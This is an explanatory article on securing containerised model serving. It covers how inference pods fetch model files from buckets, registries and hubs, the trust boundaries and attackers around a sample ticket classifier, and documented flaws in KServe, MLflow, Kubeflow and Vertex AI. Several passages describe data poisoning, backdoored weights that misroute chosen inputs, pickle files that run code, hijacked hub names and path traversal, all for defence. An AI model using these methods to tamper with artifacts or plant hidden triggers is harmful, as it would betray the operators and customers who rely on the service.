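# Security of containerised model serving: how inference services load files from an artifact store, and how to limit the damage a bad file can do

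## From training data to a running inference container

A trained machine-learning model is a set of files. A program called a model server reads those files into memory, accepts requests over a network and runs the model on each one. Engineers call this work inference, or serving. Well-known model servers include Triton, vLLM and SGLang. The server usually runs inside a container, and most such containers start without the model, then fetch its files from an artifact store and load them before answering requests.

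This arrangement is convenient, but anyone who can change the files in the store can change what the service does, and may be able to run code inside it.

### Containers, pods and buckets

A container is a process, or a small group of processes, that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine by giving it its own view of files and the network. It starts from an image, a packaged filesystem containing the program and the libraries it needs. Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers across a cluster, a pool of machines called nodes. The smallest unit it deploys is a pod, which the Kubernetes documentation page *Pods* defines as one or more containers with shared storage and network resources.

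A pod can also have an init container, which runs to completion before the main container starts. Kubernetes' *Init Containers* describes the properties that make it useful for fetching models: it has its own image, it can hold secrets that the main container cannot read, and it can leave files for the main container on a shared volume (a directory that both can open). If it fails, Kubernetes normally restarts it until it succeeds, and the main container does not start before then.

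Object storage services, such as Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage, keep named files in collections called buckets and deliver them over the network. The artifact store, from which a service fetches its model, is often a bucket, but it can also be a public hub or a container image registry.

CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, found in its annual survey that 66% of organisations hosting generative models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference. But 44% of respondents ran no machine-learning work on Kubernetes. Other platforms work in much the same way but use different terms.

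### A support-ticket classifier

An invented company with an ordinary machine-learning setup receives several thousand support tickets a day and wants each one to reach the right team, such as billing, outages or account access. Its data scientists chose a public language model with seven billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the company's own tickets, and added a classification head, a small final layer with one output per team. Version 7 of the result is stored in a bucket, under a path such as `ticket-classifier/v7/`. An init container downloads it, and a model server runs it on a GPU node that other teams' workloads share.

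The size of the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At two bytes each, seven billion parameters take 14 GB.

### What is in the folder

The weights make up nearly all of those bytes, but they are one file among many. The term for the whole set is the model artifact. A typical one, as jifengwu2k (2026), in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, lists it, has a readme, a configuration file, default settings for text generation, several tokenizer files, the weights and sometimes Python code. (Hugging Face is a company that runs a large public hub for models and publishes Transformers, a library for loading them.)

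The weights are usually in safetensors, a format that stores only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a description of them. Very large models come in several files called shards, with an index file that maps each parameter to its shard. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers splits a model when saving it only if it is larger than 50 GB, so the ticket classifier's weights stay in one file.

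`config.json` holds settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Transformers also uses it to select which of its model classes to build, so this file determines which library code runs. The tokenizer files determine how text is converted into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. Someone who edits them can spoil the predictions without changing the weights.

Many language models also come with a chat template, a short piece of template code that arranges the turns of a conversation into the one long text the model expects. In *multi_template_test*, a test repository from the account of Rocketknight1, a Hugging Face employee, the template is a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`, next to the tokenizer. A ticket classifier has no use for a chat template, but it has one anyway because the base model had one and the training script saved it with everything else.

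A model also needs code to run. As jifengwu2k points out, the configuration does not fully define the computation, and tensor names are only conventions until a program interprets them. For common architectures, that program is part of Transformers, which is included in the server's image. For unusual ones, it comes as Python files in the artifact, and Transformers runs them if the operator sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Hugging Face advises operators who set it to pin an exact revision, since the code in the repository may change later.

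The ticket team has added one more file, `labels.pkl`, which maps output numbers to team names. It is in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, so it can run code when loaded, though nobody on the team thinks of it as a program.

### From the ticket archive to the registry

The Open Source Security Foundation's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025) divides the life of a model into nine stages, from planning to monitoring. For the classifier, files start to move at data collection. A data engineer's script exports closed tickets with the name of the team that resolved each one, removes duplicates and personal details, and writes a dataset to storage.

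Next, the training job runs in a container on a GPU node and reads the dataset, the training script and the public base model. The base model brings files from strangers into the company for the first time, well before anything reaches production. While the job runs, it writes checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. Teams tend to keep these in fast, loosely managed storage. Hugging Face offers buckets for this and describes them as mutable storage for files that need no version control. At the end, a single `save_pretrained` call writes the configuration, weights and tokenizer into one directory, as The Coatless Professor's *Transformers Cheatsheet* notes.

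An evaluation job then loads the candidate model's files, runs the model on tickets that the training job never saw and writes out scores. A dangerous file therefore puts the evaluation machine at risk first.

If the scores are good enough, the pipeline uploads the directory to the store. *Scalable AI starts with storage* (Weinmeister, 2025), a Google Cloud guide, recommends paths that contain the model's name and version, and separate buckets or prefixes for development, staging and production. It also recommends that data scientists be able to write only to the development or experiment buckets, that the production deployment account have read-only access, and that automated tests run between development and production.

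The next step is to register the model in a model registry, a catalogue that maps each model's name and version to the location of its files. MLflow, a widely used open-source registry, numbers the versions of each model automatically. An entry also holds the ID of the training run that produced the files, which can stay where they are. People can attach tags to a version, such as `validation_status:approved`, but a tag does not prevent deployment unless the deployment tooling checks it.

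MLflow also has aliases, changeable names that each point to one model version. A team can set its production service to load the alias `champion`, then release version 7 by moving `champion` from version 6. Anyone with permission to move the alias can therefore change what production loads without write access to the model files.

### From a deployment request to live traffic

To deploy version 7, an engineer or an automated pipeline submits a short specification to the cluster, giving the model, its address, the amount of memory and one GPU. Suppose the company uses KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes. Its controller adds an init container to the pod and passes it two arguments, the source address and a destination directory such as `/mnt/models`. If the address is a registry name, a downloader like the one in pkg.go.dev's *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer*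 (2026) first uses the name and version to look up where the model is stored.

Kubernetes now picks a node with a free GPU, pulls the images and runs the init container. The init container authenticates to the bucket, copies the files to the shared volume and exits. Intel's *Model Caching* shows the same sequence for packaged inference services. There, the init container receives the access token for restricted models as a Kubernetes secret. One service may load files from several addresses. KServe's *Multiple Storage URIs* shows a setup that loads a base model from one path and adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, from another.

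The download can also happen again without a new deployment. If a pod restarts, Kubernetes reruns all its init containers, and if a node fails, Kubernetes creates a replacement pod on another node, which runs them too. Suppose someone overwrites a file under `v7/`. The running pods keep the old copy in memory. If a node later fails, the replacement pod downloads the new file, and two different models are then in production under one version number, with no deployment on record to explain the difference.

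After the download, the service loads the model. Hugging Face explains that in the basic method, Transformers builds the model with random weights, reads the trained weights from the file and replaces the random ones with them. This needs memory for two copies of the weights, 28 GB for the classifier. A newer method starts by building the model without weights, so it needs memory for only one copy. It fills the GPU's memory first, then ordinary memory, then disk. Loading takes up most of the start-up time for big models. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer*, which tests a 141 GB model with 70 billion parameters, puts the loading time at many minutes.

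Meanwhile the pod gets no requests. Kubernetes can test it at intervals with a readiness probe, and Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* states that a pod with such a probe receives traffic only once the probe succeeds. An HTTP probe succeeds when the server returns a status code from 200 to 399. A passing probe is therefore evidence only that the server answers, not that it loaded the right model. It also can't prevent harm from loading a bad file, because the server has already opened every file it needs by the time the probe passes.

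Once the pod is ready, it stops loading model files and starts receiving customers' tickets. Each ticket arrives as a network request. The tokenizer turns its text into numbers, the GPU computes a score for each team, and the server returns the name of the highest-scoring team.

Some weeks later, version 8 of the model is ready. Kubernetes creates new pods from the changed specification rather than altering the running ones. KServe's *Canary Rollout Example* shows a cautious way to do this, available only in serverless mode. The engineer changes the model's address and sends 10% of requests to the new pod while the old one handles 90%. If the new model does well, it gets all the traffic and the old pods shut down; otherwise, the engineer sets its share to zero.

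This kind of canary tests predictions well but offers little protection against a file that runs code. The new pod has to load the file before it can answer any requests, and it does so with the same credentials and network access as any other pod. Cutting the new pod's traffic may not stop it, since the pod list that KServe prints just after a rollback shows the rejected version still running.

### Why the model stays out of the image

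An engineer could avoid the download by copying the model into the server's image. Weinmeister calls this the simplest approach but recommends it only for small models and quick prototypes, because the images become very large and slow to build and move. Google Cloud's *Best practices* puts the limit at about 10 GB, which the ticket classifier exceeds.

The second reason is that when the model is inside the image, every new model requires a full rebuild. How much this matters depends on how often a team deploys models. CNCF found that only 7% of organisations do so daily and 47% do so occasionally. But the server also needs security patches, even when the model hasn't changed, and few people want to rebuild and ship 14 GB to fix a library.

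The third reason is reuse. The company may want to run the classifier in a nightly batch job as well as in the live service, and both can load the same copy from a bucket.

One compromise is to package the model as a container image separate from the server's, as Red Hat's *Storing models* describes. A looser option is for the server to fetch its model directly from a public site at start-up. Google Cloud advises against this, partly because the model on the site could change.

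When the model is stored separately from the server image, security checks on the image do not cover the model. Companies with decent security practice scan a server image for known flaws, sign it and approve it before it runs. If the company built its server image in March and finished version 7 of the model in June, the file that determines how the service behaves arrived three months after those checks. The image's digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any byte of the image changes, will still match in June, but it does not cover the model. If the model were inside the image, one digest would cover both. This would fix which model file runs, though it would not make a bad file safe.

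### What an attacker would want from it

A ticket classifier sounds like a dull target. Much of its value to an attacker lies in where it runs.

An attacker's first target is probably the cloud credentials. Something in the pod must have permission to read the bucket, and on Google Cloud a workload can get its credentials from the metadata server, an internal address that the workload can query. Code running inside the model server can often get the same credentials there. If the company carelessly granted access to every bucket in the project, the attacker gets that access too. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* covers this kind of route from machine-learning infrastructure to a company's wider data.

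The requests themselves are valuable because customers put names, account numbers and occasionally passwords into support tickets, and the model server has to read all of this as plain text.

An attacker may also want to steal the weights. OpenSSF gives the example of an intruder in the deployment environment who copies the model file from the server. This could be the worst loss for a company whose product is its model. It matters less here because anyone can download the base model, but a model fine-tuned on private tickets may have memorised parts of them.

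An attacker who escapes the container, or finds a Kubernetes credential inside it, can also try to reach other teams' pods on the same GPU node.

An attacker can alter predictions without executing any code. Someone with write access to the bucket could replace the weights with ones that route tickets normally, except for those that mention a certain invoice number, which would go to a queue nobody reads. The pod would start and pass its readiness probe as usual, and accuracy on the company's test tickets would barely change.

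## Trust boundaries in the pipeline and who can attack across them

Version 7 of the ticket classifier depends on a stranger who published the base model, customers who wrote the tickets, a training job, a bucket and a downloader. Each step accepts files or requests from the one before it, often with few checks. Security engineers mark a system's trust boundaries to find handovers that need better checks.

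### What a trust boundary is

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines a trust boundary as a logical construct that separates areas of a system with different levels of trust. A forum discussion, *What makes trust boundaries a challenging concept?*, defines it as "where principals can interact". A principal is any person, program or account that a system can tell apart from others and give its own permissions.

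*Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, adds the condition that a security control must separate the principals. By that definition, a bucket that everyone can write to has no trust boundary around it. Microsoft's broader definition is more useful for a model pipeline, because engineers most need to find the handovers that have no control. A trust boundary in a pipeline is therefore any point where data or control passes from a party with one level of trust to a component that trusts it differently, whether or not anything checks what passes.

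"Security boundary" is a narrower term than "trust boundary". The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* cites, at second hand, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, who describes a security boundary as a wall that code and data can cross only if a security policy authorises it. Few of the ticket classifier's many trust boundaries meet that definition.

### Eight boundaries around the ticket classifier

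| Boundary | What crosses | Who controls it | What the receiver assumes | What breaks if that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hub to company | Base model, its code, software packages | Whoever holds the publisher's account | The name identifies an honest author | A stranger's code runs in the training job, or the company builds on a doctored model |
| Data source to training job | Ticket text and team labels | Customers write the text; support staff determine the labels | Old tickets are honest records | The model learns a pattern that an outsider planted |
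| Training job to store | Weights, configuration, tokenizer, `labels.pkl` | Everything that runs inside the job | The approved script made these files | A bad artifact gets an ordinary version number |
| Store to cluster | The files under `v7/` | Everyone with write access to the bucket | These are the files that passed evaluation | Production loads something nobody tested |
| Downloader to server | Files on the shared volume | The init container, and whoever chose the files' names and contents | The folder holds one approved model | The server loads or runs planted files |
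| Client to server | Ticket text and other request fields | Customers, and any program that can reach the server | A gateway has checked the request | A stranger exploits a flaw in the server or uses its management functions |
| Container to host | Calls to the operating system and GPU driver | Any code inside the container | The kernel and driver refuse harmful calls | The attacker controls the node and every pod on it |
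| Tenant to tenant | Network traffic and data in shared services | Other teams' workloads | The platform keeps teams apart | One team's breach exposes another team's models and data |

The company chose its base model by name, which is weak evidence of who wrote the files. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker can re-register an abandoned account name and recreate a deleted model's path. A pipeline that fetches models by name alone then downloads the attacker's files. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but still considers it a threat to any organisation that fetches models this way.

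Software packages cross the same boundary. *(A)iSpy* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes an add-on for a machine-learning runtime, the library that executes a model, under a name similar to a well-known one. Engineers install the add-on to make their models faster, and it registers itself as part of the runtime. It needs no special system privileges, which helps it go unnoticed. At the ticket company, such a package could end up in the training image, the server image or both, and inspecting the model files would not reveal it.

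The second boundary is easy to overlook because the tickets come from the company's own archive, even though customers wrote them and anyone can become a customer. An attacker who files enough real billing questions containing the same odd phrase may train the next version of the model to associate that phrase with billing. The attack takes patience, and it works only if the data engineer's deduplication script keeps the tickets.

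When the training job uploads its results, the store checks the job's credentials and saves whatever arrives. Anything that runs inside the job may be able to use those credentials, including installed packages and any Python code that came with the base model.

Files can also change after the upload. *Sentry* (2025) proposes a system for checking signatures on models and datasets as they load. Its threat model covers tampering in transit, at the hub and on the user's own storage, at any point until the data reaches GPU memory. The company's June evaluation of version 7 is evidence about the files a pod loads in September only if nobody has changed them since.

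The model server has little protection against bad files that the downloader puts on the shared volume. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, the security guide for Triton, some of the server's backends run code from the model folder with whatever file, network and credential access the process has. Triton provides no sandbox for this code. NVIDIA tells operators to restrict who can write to the folder and to review executable code before deployment, so bad files have to be stopped at an earlier boundary. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47487* describes a flaw in Triton's MLflow plugin that let a user read or change files outside the folder by supplying a file path in place of a model name.

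NVIDIA designed Triton to run behind a gateway, so that it handles only trusted, validated requests. NVIDIA's guide also tells developers to treat values from a request as untrusted, even when the caller has logged in and has permission. Both pieces of advice make sense for the classifier, because a gateway can verify that the caller is the company's ticketing system, but the text that system forwards comes from a stranger.

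Gateways and front ends have flaws too. Kubeflow is an open-source collection of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, and its Pipelines component runs multi-step jobs such as training and evaluation. OSV's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026) records a flaw in versions of Pipelines before 2.17.0 that let anyone who could reach the web front end send requests through it without logging in, even with the authorisation setting turned on. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on their behalf, often to internal addresses they could not reach directly. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

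The last boundary, between tenants (teams that share the cluster), is often the weakest. Knative, a Kubernetes add-on that KServe can use, has a threat model in which several teams from one organisation share machines and the platform should protect each team from the others' misconduct, deliberate or not. By contrast, Kubeflow's *Multi-user Isolation* warns that Kubeflow makes "no hard security guarantees" about the separation between user profiles, which is no stronger than the separation between Kubernetes namespaces, the named groups into which a cluster divides its resources.

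A new release can also remove a trust boundary, as happened in Kubeflow Pipelines. Version 2.18.1 restricted two routes to a shared service that holds metadata about everyone's artifacts. The restrictions limited some screens in the user interface, and version 2.18.2 reopened the routes. Any tenant's program that can reach either route can now read or change another profile's metadata. Kubeflow advises operators who need isolation to keep the old restrictions and accept the loss of features.

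### Four attackers

Most attacks on the classifier start from one of four positions.

The *publisher* is the author of a public model. This attacker chooses every byte in the repository, including any code, but has no account at the company and must wait for someone there to download the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) distinguishes a developer who uploads a harmful model on purpose from someone who hijacks a respected maintainer's account. The hijacker is harder to guard against, because a company that checks the maintainer's reputation will find that it is good. The study adds that some contributors publish unsafe code accidentally.

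A *store writer* is any person or job that can add, replace or delete files in the artifact store. It could be a disgruntled employee, an outsider with a leaked key, or a training job that has loaded something malicious. A store writer may have no permissions in the cluster.

A *request sender* controls data that reaches the model server over the network, but none of the server's files. For the classifier, the request senders are programs that can connect to the server and customers whose text the ticketing system forwards. A customer can usually choose only the text, while a program with a direct connection can choose every field of the request and may find management functions that the company never meant to expose.

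The *neighbour* is another tenant on the same node. It legitimately runs code in a separate container, and shares the operating system kernel and the GPU driver with the classifier. Usually the tenant itself is harmless, and the attacker is an outsider who has broken into one of its pods.

An attacker can move from one position to another. Suppose a publisher's model runs code when the training job loads it. The publisher can then use the job's credentials to write to the store, which makes them a store writer as well. If they upload a doctored version 8, it runs code in the production pod. That pod shares a node with other teams' workloads, so the publisher also becomes a neighbour.

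A request sender can attack through the registry in a similar way. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were using a request-forgery flaw in MLflow to steal credentials and secrets. If the stolen credentials allow writing to the bucket, an attacker who started with only network access to a registry can replace production models.

### How the Kubeflow auditors ranked the threats

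In August and September 2025, two researchers from the security company Ada Logics audited six Kubeflow projects, including Pipelines, the notebook service and the model registry. CNCF paid for the audit. *Kubeflow Security Audit* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025) lists 14 issues: three critical, seven moderate, two low and two informational. The researchers also wrote a threat model for each project, and these apply well beyond Kubeflow.

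The auditors assign a level of trust to each of eight kinds of actor. Cluster administrators and Kubeflow maintainers get high trust. People who run or contribute to external services such as cloud storage get low trust, as do Kubeflow code contributors and ordinary cluster users. People who maintain or contribute to third-party packages get no trust.

The auditors place low trust in ordinary users, even though most of them are colleagues, partly because of possible motives such as grievance, money or ideology, and partly because of what an attack would gain. A cluster user starts with few privileges and so has the most to gain by escalating. An administrator can already do everything, so the auditors give little attention to attacks that require administrator access, and the four attackers above do not include the administrator.

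The auditors sort their list by privilege and place storage maintainers above cluster users, even though they note that storage maintainers have no direct privileges in the cluster. The order makes more sense as a ranking of influence.

In the threat model, Kubeflow reads datasets and models from cloud storage, which has its own separate accounts and permissions. Someone without a cluster account can therefore have write access to the bucket, and the cluster's access rules don't apply to them. But when Kubeflow fetches their files, it handles them with its own privileges. If it handles them unsafely, an attacker could go from having no cluster access to impersonating an administrator.

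The audit found flaws in code that downloads files from buckets, but this argument does not depend on any one bug. An attacker who can write to the store does not always need a flaw, because the model registry may trust the bucket behind it. A replaced model can then spread to every service that loads it.

Two of the three critical findings were in automated build and test jobs. They could let outside contributors run commands in those jobs and, in one case, perhaps take over the project's repository. The ticket company would receive such an attack as an ordinary software update.

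The third critical finding is an example of a false assumption at a boundary. Two Kubeflow services had code meant to verify who was making a request, but it only looked for a header containing a username. Anyone able to send requests to either service could put someone else's name in it. This design would be reasonable if every request came through a gateway that had verified the user and set the header itself, but a neighbour who can connect directly bypasses the gateway. The auditors ran out of time to assess this finding fully and warned that its severity could change.

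Kubeflow's maintainers have since addressed the issues, according to Cloud Native Now's *Kubeflow’s Graduation Is a Vote for Kubernetes as the AI Control Plane*. On August 17, 2026, CNCF announced that Kubeflow had reached graduated status, the foundation's highest level of maturity. The public record of the maximum-severity flaw in the Pipelines front end appeared eleven days later. An audit's account of who can attack from where stays useful for much longer than its list of bugs, which covers only some of those in one version of the code.

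### Who can write to an internal bucket

Many people and systems may be able to write to an internal bucket, yet engineers often trust it because it is internal. Suppose the ticket company keeps everything in one bucket, although Google Cloud recommends separating development from production. Five data scientists can write to it from their notebooks. The training job saves models there, the evaluation job saves scores, and the release pipeline copies finished versions into place. The build system has a key because it once uploaded test models, and an outside vendor that corrects ticket labels has another. Two platform engineers administer the bucket.

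In total, twelve writers can change files in the artifact store for this one service. A leaked key from any of them would be enough to replace version 7, even without permission to deploy anything to the cluster.

Even twelve is an undercount, because anyone who can edit the training script can decide what the training job writes. So can the author of any package in the training image, and the publisher of the base model if its code runs there. The vendor also has its own employees and suppliers, and the company probably knows nothing about them.

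A separate production bucket would help a lot, because only the release pipeline and the two platform engineers would need to write to it. That cuts the direct writers from twelve to three. But the pipeline copies models from the development bucket, where all twelve can still write. The pipeline will promote a doctored model that passes its tests, and accuracy tests are poor at finding deliberate sabotage.

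Kubeflow's history suggests that such loose arrangements are common. Its older documentation, *Multi-user Isolation for Pipelines*, lists the storage for pipeline artifacts among the resources that users shared "without access control", so every user of the platform could potentially write to the store. J vK (2025) announced a replacement store in August 2025, in *MinIO S3 storage replaced by SeaweedFS with hard multi-tenancy*, and thanked the companies that had worked on the change over five years. Version 1.11 of the platform then added credentials for each namespace, according to Kubeflow's release announcement.

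A company that installed Kubeflow before then and kept the default store had an internal bucket in the usual sense, meaning that it sat inside the cluster and outsiders could not normally reach it. This did not protect the bucket from the data scientist's compromised notebook. An engineer can judge whether a bucket deserves trust by listing everything that can write to it and checking what each writer runs.

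### A file that runs code and a model that misbehaves

Someone who can write to the store can harm the classifier in two ways. They can plant a file that runs code when a program loads it, such as a doctored `labels.pkl`, or leave a file that loads cleanly but holds a model trained or edited to misbehave. Korczynski and Korczynski describe both attacks for the model registry, and note that an attacker could change the weights so that the model fails only on chosen inputs.

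If a malicious file gets code to run, the harm can spread as far as the process's permissions allow, and sometimes further. This can also happen after the file has loaded. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covers malicious models that act during loading, inference or training, some of which misuse the framework's legitimate functions instead of bringing their own code. The absence of suspicious behaviour at start-up is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe.

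The harm from changing a model's behaviour depends on what the company does with the answers. The classifier only returns a team name, so the worst result is probably that important tickets go to the wrong people. The same attack on a model that approves refunds would cost the company more. Such attacks may take very little skill. Anyone who can write to the artifact store can sabotage the service by swapping "billing" and "outages" in the labels file, without touching the weights or running any code. Support staff would notice that swap within the hour, but a change that affects only one customer's tickets could go unnoticed for months.

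Hostile code and sabotaged models need different controls. Limiting a container's network access and credentials can contain hostile code, but it does not prevent a sabotaged model from giving wrong answers. A file format that cannot hold instructions stops the weights file from running code, but it can still store sabotaged weights. Testing the model on held-out tickets may catch clumsy sabotage, but any code in the files has already run by then.

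Some attacks combine the two. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), a malicious developer takes a benign model, adds altered metadata and a modified wrapper (the code that calls the model), and uploads the bundle to a public site. Once someone runs it, hidden logic in the wrapper changes the model's behaviour under chosen conditions. The weights are unchanged, so a check that covers only the weights finds nothing wrong. A company could avoid this attack by refusing to run the wrapper, but it would still be exposed to a publisher who had altered the weights.

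## The artifact store and the download step

A deployment request for the ticket classifier contains a short name, but the server needs 14 GB of files. Several programs turn that name into files on disk, each using text that someone else wrote, such as a registry entry or the name of an object in a bucket.

### From a name to files on disk

Suppose the request gives the model as `model-registry://ticket-classifier/v7`. The downloader that pkg.go.dev documents looks this up in the registry, which returns an ordinary address, such as `gs://acme-models/ticket-classifier/v7/`. The downloader passes that address to KServe's storage code, which chooses a download method by the address's prefix: `gs://` for Google Cloud Storage, `s3://` for Amazon S3, `https://` for a web server. KServe can also fetch models from Azure, Git repositories, Hugging Face, Kubernetes volumes and container images.

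Unless the store is public, the downloader also needs credentials, which ideally let it read this model and nothing else.

Next, the downloader lists the files to fetch. A typical bucket has no real folders. An object's full name is a single string, such as `ticket-classifier/v7/config.json`, in which the slashes are ordinary characters. To fetch a "folder", the downloader lists every object whose name starts with `ticket-classifier/v7/` at that moment, including any that someone added an hour ago. For each object, it removes the shared prefix, appends the rest of the name to a local folder's path and writes the bytes there, so whoever names an object in the bucket helps decide where the file is written on disk.

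Some artifacts arrive as a single archive, which the downloader has to unpack. An archive has its own file names, so the same problem comes up here.

None of these steps checks that the files are the ones the company evaluated. The encrypted connection to the store prevents tampering during the download, but it does not protect against files that were altered beforehand.

### Buckets, registries, hubs and images

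| Store | Typical reference | Who can write | How the content can change | A reference that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | `gs://acme-models/ticket-classifier/v7/` | Every account with write access | Someone overwrites, adds or deletes an object | The path plus a recorded digest of each file |
| Model registry | A name with a version number or alias | People who can edit entries, and everyone who can write to the storage behind them | Someone moves the alias, edits the entry or changes the files behind it | An entry that includes digests, if the downloader checks them |
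| Public hub | `Author/ModelName` | Whoever holds the publisher's account | The publisher uploads a new revision, or someone else takes over the name | The full ID of one commit (a saved state of the repository) |
| Container registry | `myuser/mymodel:1.0` | Every account that can push images | Someone pushes another image under the same tag | The image's digest |

A tag is a label that people can move from one image to another. Both `latest` and `1.0` are tags, so either can change unless the registry forbids it, even though `1.0` looks more permanent. Container registries have an advantage because they already identify every image by its digest, and Kubernetes can request an image by digest.

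KServe's modelcars feature can load a model from a container image. As KServe's *Serving models with OCI images* explains, an engineer copies the model files into a small image, pushes it to a registry and gives KServe the image's `oci://` address. (OCI, the Open Container Initiative, publishes the standard image format.) KServe runs that image as an extra container in the pod and creates a link so the server can read the model files. A node that already has the image doesn't need to download it again for the next pod.

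If an image has a specific tag such as `1.0`, a node uses the copy it already has. With `latest` or no tag, Kubernetes contacts the registry each time a pod starts. KServe recommends a specific tag because it makes start-up faster. But if someone pushes a different image under `1.0`, nodes with a cached copy can keep serving the old model for as long as that copy lasts, while new nodes fetch the new one. Identifying the image by digest allows the same caching without this problem.

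With modelcars, the extra container runs two small programs from the model's own image, one to create the link and one to keep the container alive. Someone who can push a doctored image can therefore run code in the pod even if the model files are harmless. The containers in the pod can also see one another's processes. A company that uses modelcars should check model images as strictly as server images.

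The ModelPack specification (CNCF, 2025) avoids this. It packages a model in the container image format but treats the files as opaque data. Kubernetes can mount the package as a volume, so the server can read the files without running any program from the package. This looks like the better design for a new cluster.

### Overwriting a version in place

People often overwrite artifacts for innocent reasons. For example, a data scientist might find a misspelt team name in `labels.pkl` and upload a corrected copy to `v7/` because a new version would need another review. The next replacement pod will load the corrected file, although nobody has evaluated it. An attacker with the same access could make a more harmful change in the same way.

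Many buckets can keep old copies of overwritten objects. This helps with recovery, but requesting an object by name still returns the newest copy. On Google Cloud Storage, replacing an object requires permission to delete, so an account that can only create objects can't overwrite anything. On Amazon S3, Object Lock protects the old copy, but someone can still upload a newer one under the same name, so the downloader has to specify a version ID to get the protected copy.

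A client library can also upload a model to the wrong bucket. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Python library for Vertex AI, Google Cloud's managed machine-learning platform. The library used a predictable default name for its upload bucket and did not check who owned the bucket. Bucket names are unique across all customers, so an attacker with no access to the victim's project could create the bucket first in their own project. The victim's library would then upload the model to that bucket, where the attacker could replace it with one that ran code in the victim's serving environment.

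Google fixed this in two steps, according to The Hacker News (2026). Version 1.144.0 of the library added a random part to the bucket name, which makes the name hard to guess. Version 1.148.0, released two weeks later, fixed the underlying mistake by adding an ownership check. The Hacker News also advises users to name their own bucket, and to update the library in notebooks and training pipelines as well as in production, because the flaw is in the program that uploads.

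### Abandoned names on a public hub

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) details Unit 42's work on abandoned Hugging Face account names, which an attacker can exploit in two situations.

Suppose the classifier's base model came from a small laboratory. If the lab deletes its account, the model disappears and the company's next training run fails with a "not found" error. Somebody will probably investigate, so an attacker has only a limited time to register the lab's old account name and upload a replacement.

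A sale of the lab is more dangerous if the buyer moves the model to its own account and deletes the lab's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so the company's scripts keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. If an attacker then registers the lab's old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the scripts fetch the attacker's files without interruption.

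Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models whose authors no longer had a Hugging Face account. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model that connected back to their own machine when it ran. Both deployments gave them access to the environment that served the model. On Vertex AI this was a dedicated container with limited scope, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the serving endpoint. They removed the harmful code afterwards. Since they reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment.

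The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to reusable names. Some of these references are in default settings or example notebooks, where a team reviewing its production code might miss them. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also offered vulnerable models, so a company can load a hijacked model without contacting Hugging Face.

Pinning a commit blocks this attack. Hugging Face's loading functions accept a commit ID as the `revision` setting. The repositories use Git, which computes that ID from a repository's contents and history. The attacker's new repository will not contain the old commit, so the download fails.

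Even with a pinned commit, the company still depends on the hub to store and deliver the right files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Users who had recorded digests of their own downloads could check those files themselves.

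### Registry entries that point to the wrong place

Attackers can also misuse a registry without moving an alias. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2614* describes a flaw in MLflow that attackers could exploit without logging in. MLflow normally checks the source address of a new model version, but it skipped the check if the request included a tag marking the entry as a stored prompt. An attacker could therefore register any path on the server's disk as a model's location.

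A second function in MLflow sends model files to users who request them. It used to return whatever file was at the path in the entry, which might be a configuration file containing a database password. Attackers could use the flaw to read files but not change them. OSV's *CVE-2026-2614* lists version 3.9.0 and earlier as affected and 3.10.0 as fixed.

CodeAnt AI's *Path Traversal / Arbitrary File Read in MLflow Model* faults both functions, because the second used the stored path without checking it again. Checking the path at the moment of use would have stopped the attack, and would also catch bad entries that reached the database another way.

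An entry can also hold a network address that the downloader should never contact. Korczynski and Korczynski found that KServe's HTTPS downloader sent requests to any address given in the deployment, which allows server-side request forgery. For a similar flaw in Kubeflow Pipelines, the auditors recommend allowing only listed domains, blocking internal addresses, and repeating the check after every redirect.

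### Object names that lead outside the model folder

In a file path, `..` means the folder one level up. Google Cloud Storage allows `..` in an object's name, where it has no special meaning. When a downloader turns that name into a local path, `..` refers to the parent folder again.

Korczynski and Korczynski found that KServe's Google Cloud Storage downloader did this without any check. Their issue ADA-KUBEFL-03 traces what happens to each object:

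1. KServe removes the shared prefix from the object's name.
2. It joins the rest to the path of the model folder.
3. If a file already exists at the resulting path, KServe deletes it.
4. It creates a new file there and copies the object's bytes into it.

If an object is named `ticket-classifier/v7/../settings.json` and the model folder is `/mnt/models/v7`, step 1 leaves `../settings.json`. Step 2 then produces `/mnt/models/settings.json`, which is outside the model folder. If another program keeps its settings in that file, KServe replaces them with the attacker's version.

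The auditors confirmed the flaw with a test that replaced a mock account file in a temporary folder. They rated it moderate because the attacker must already be able to write to the bucket. A quick review suggested that the S3 downloader had the same flaw.

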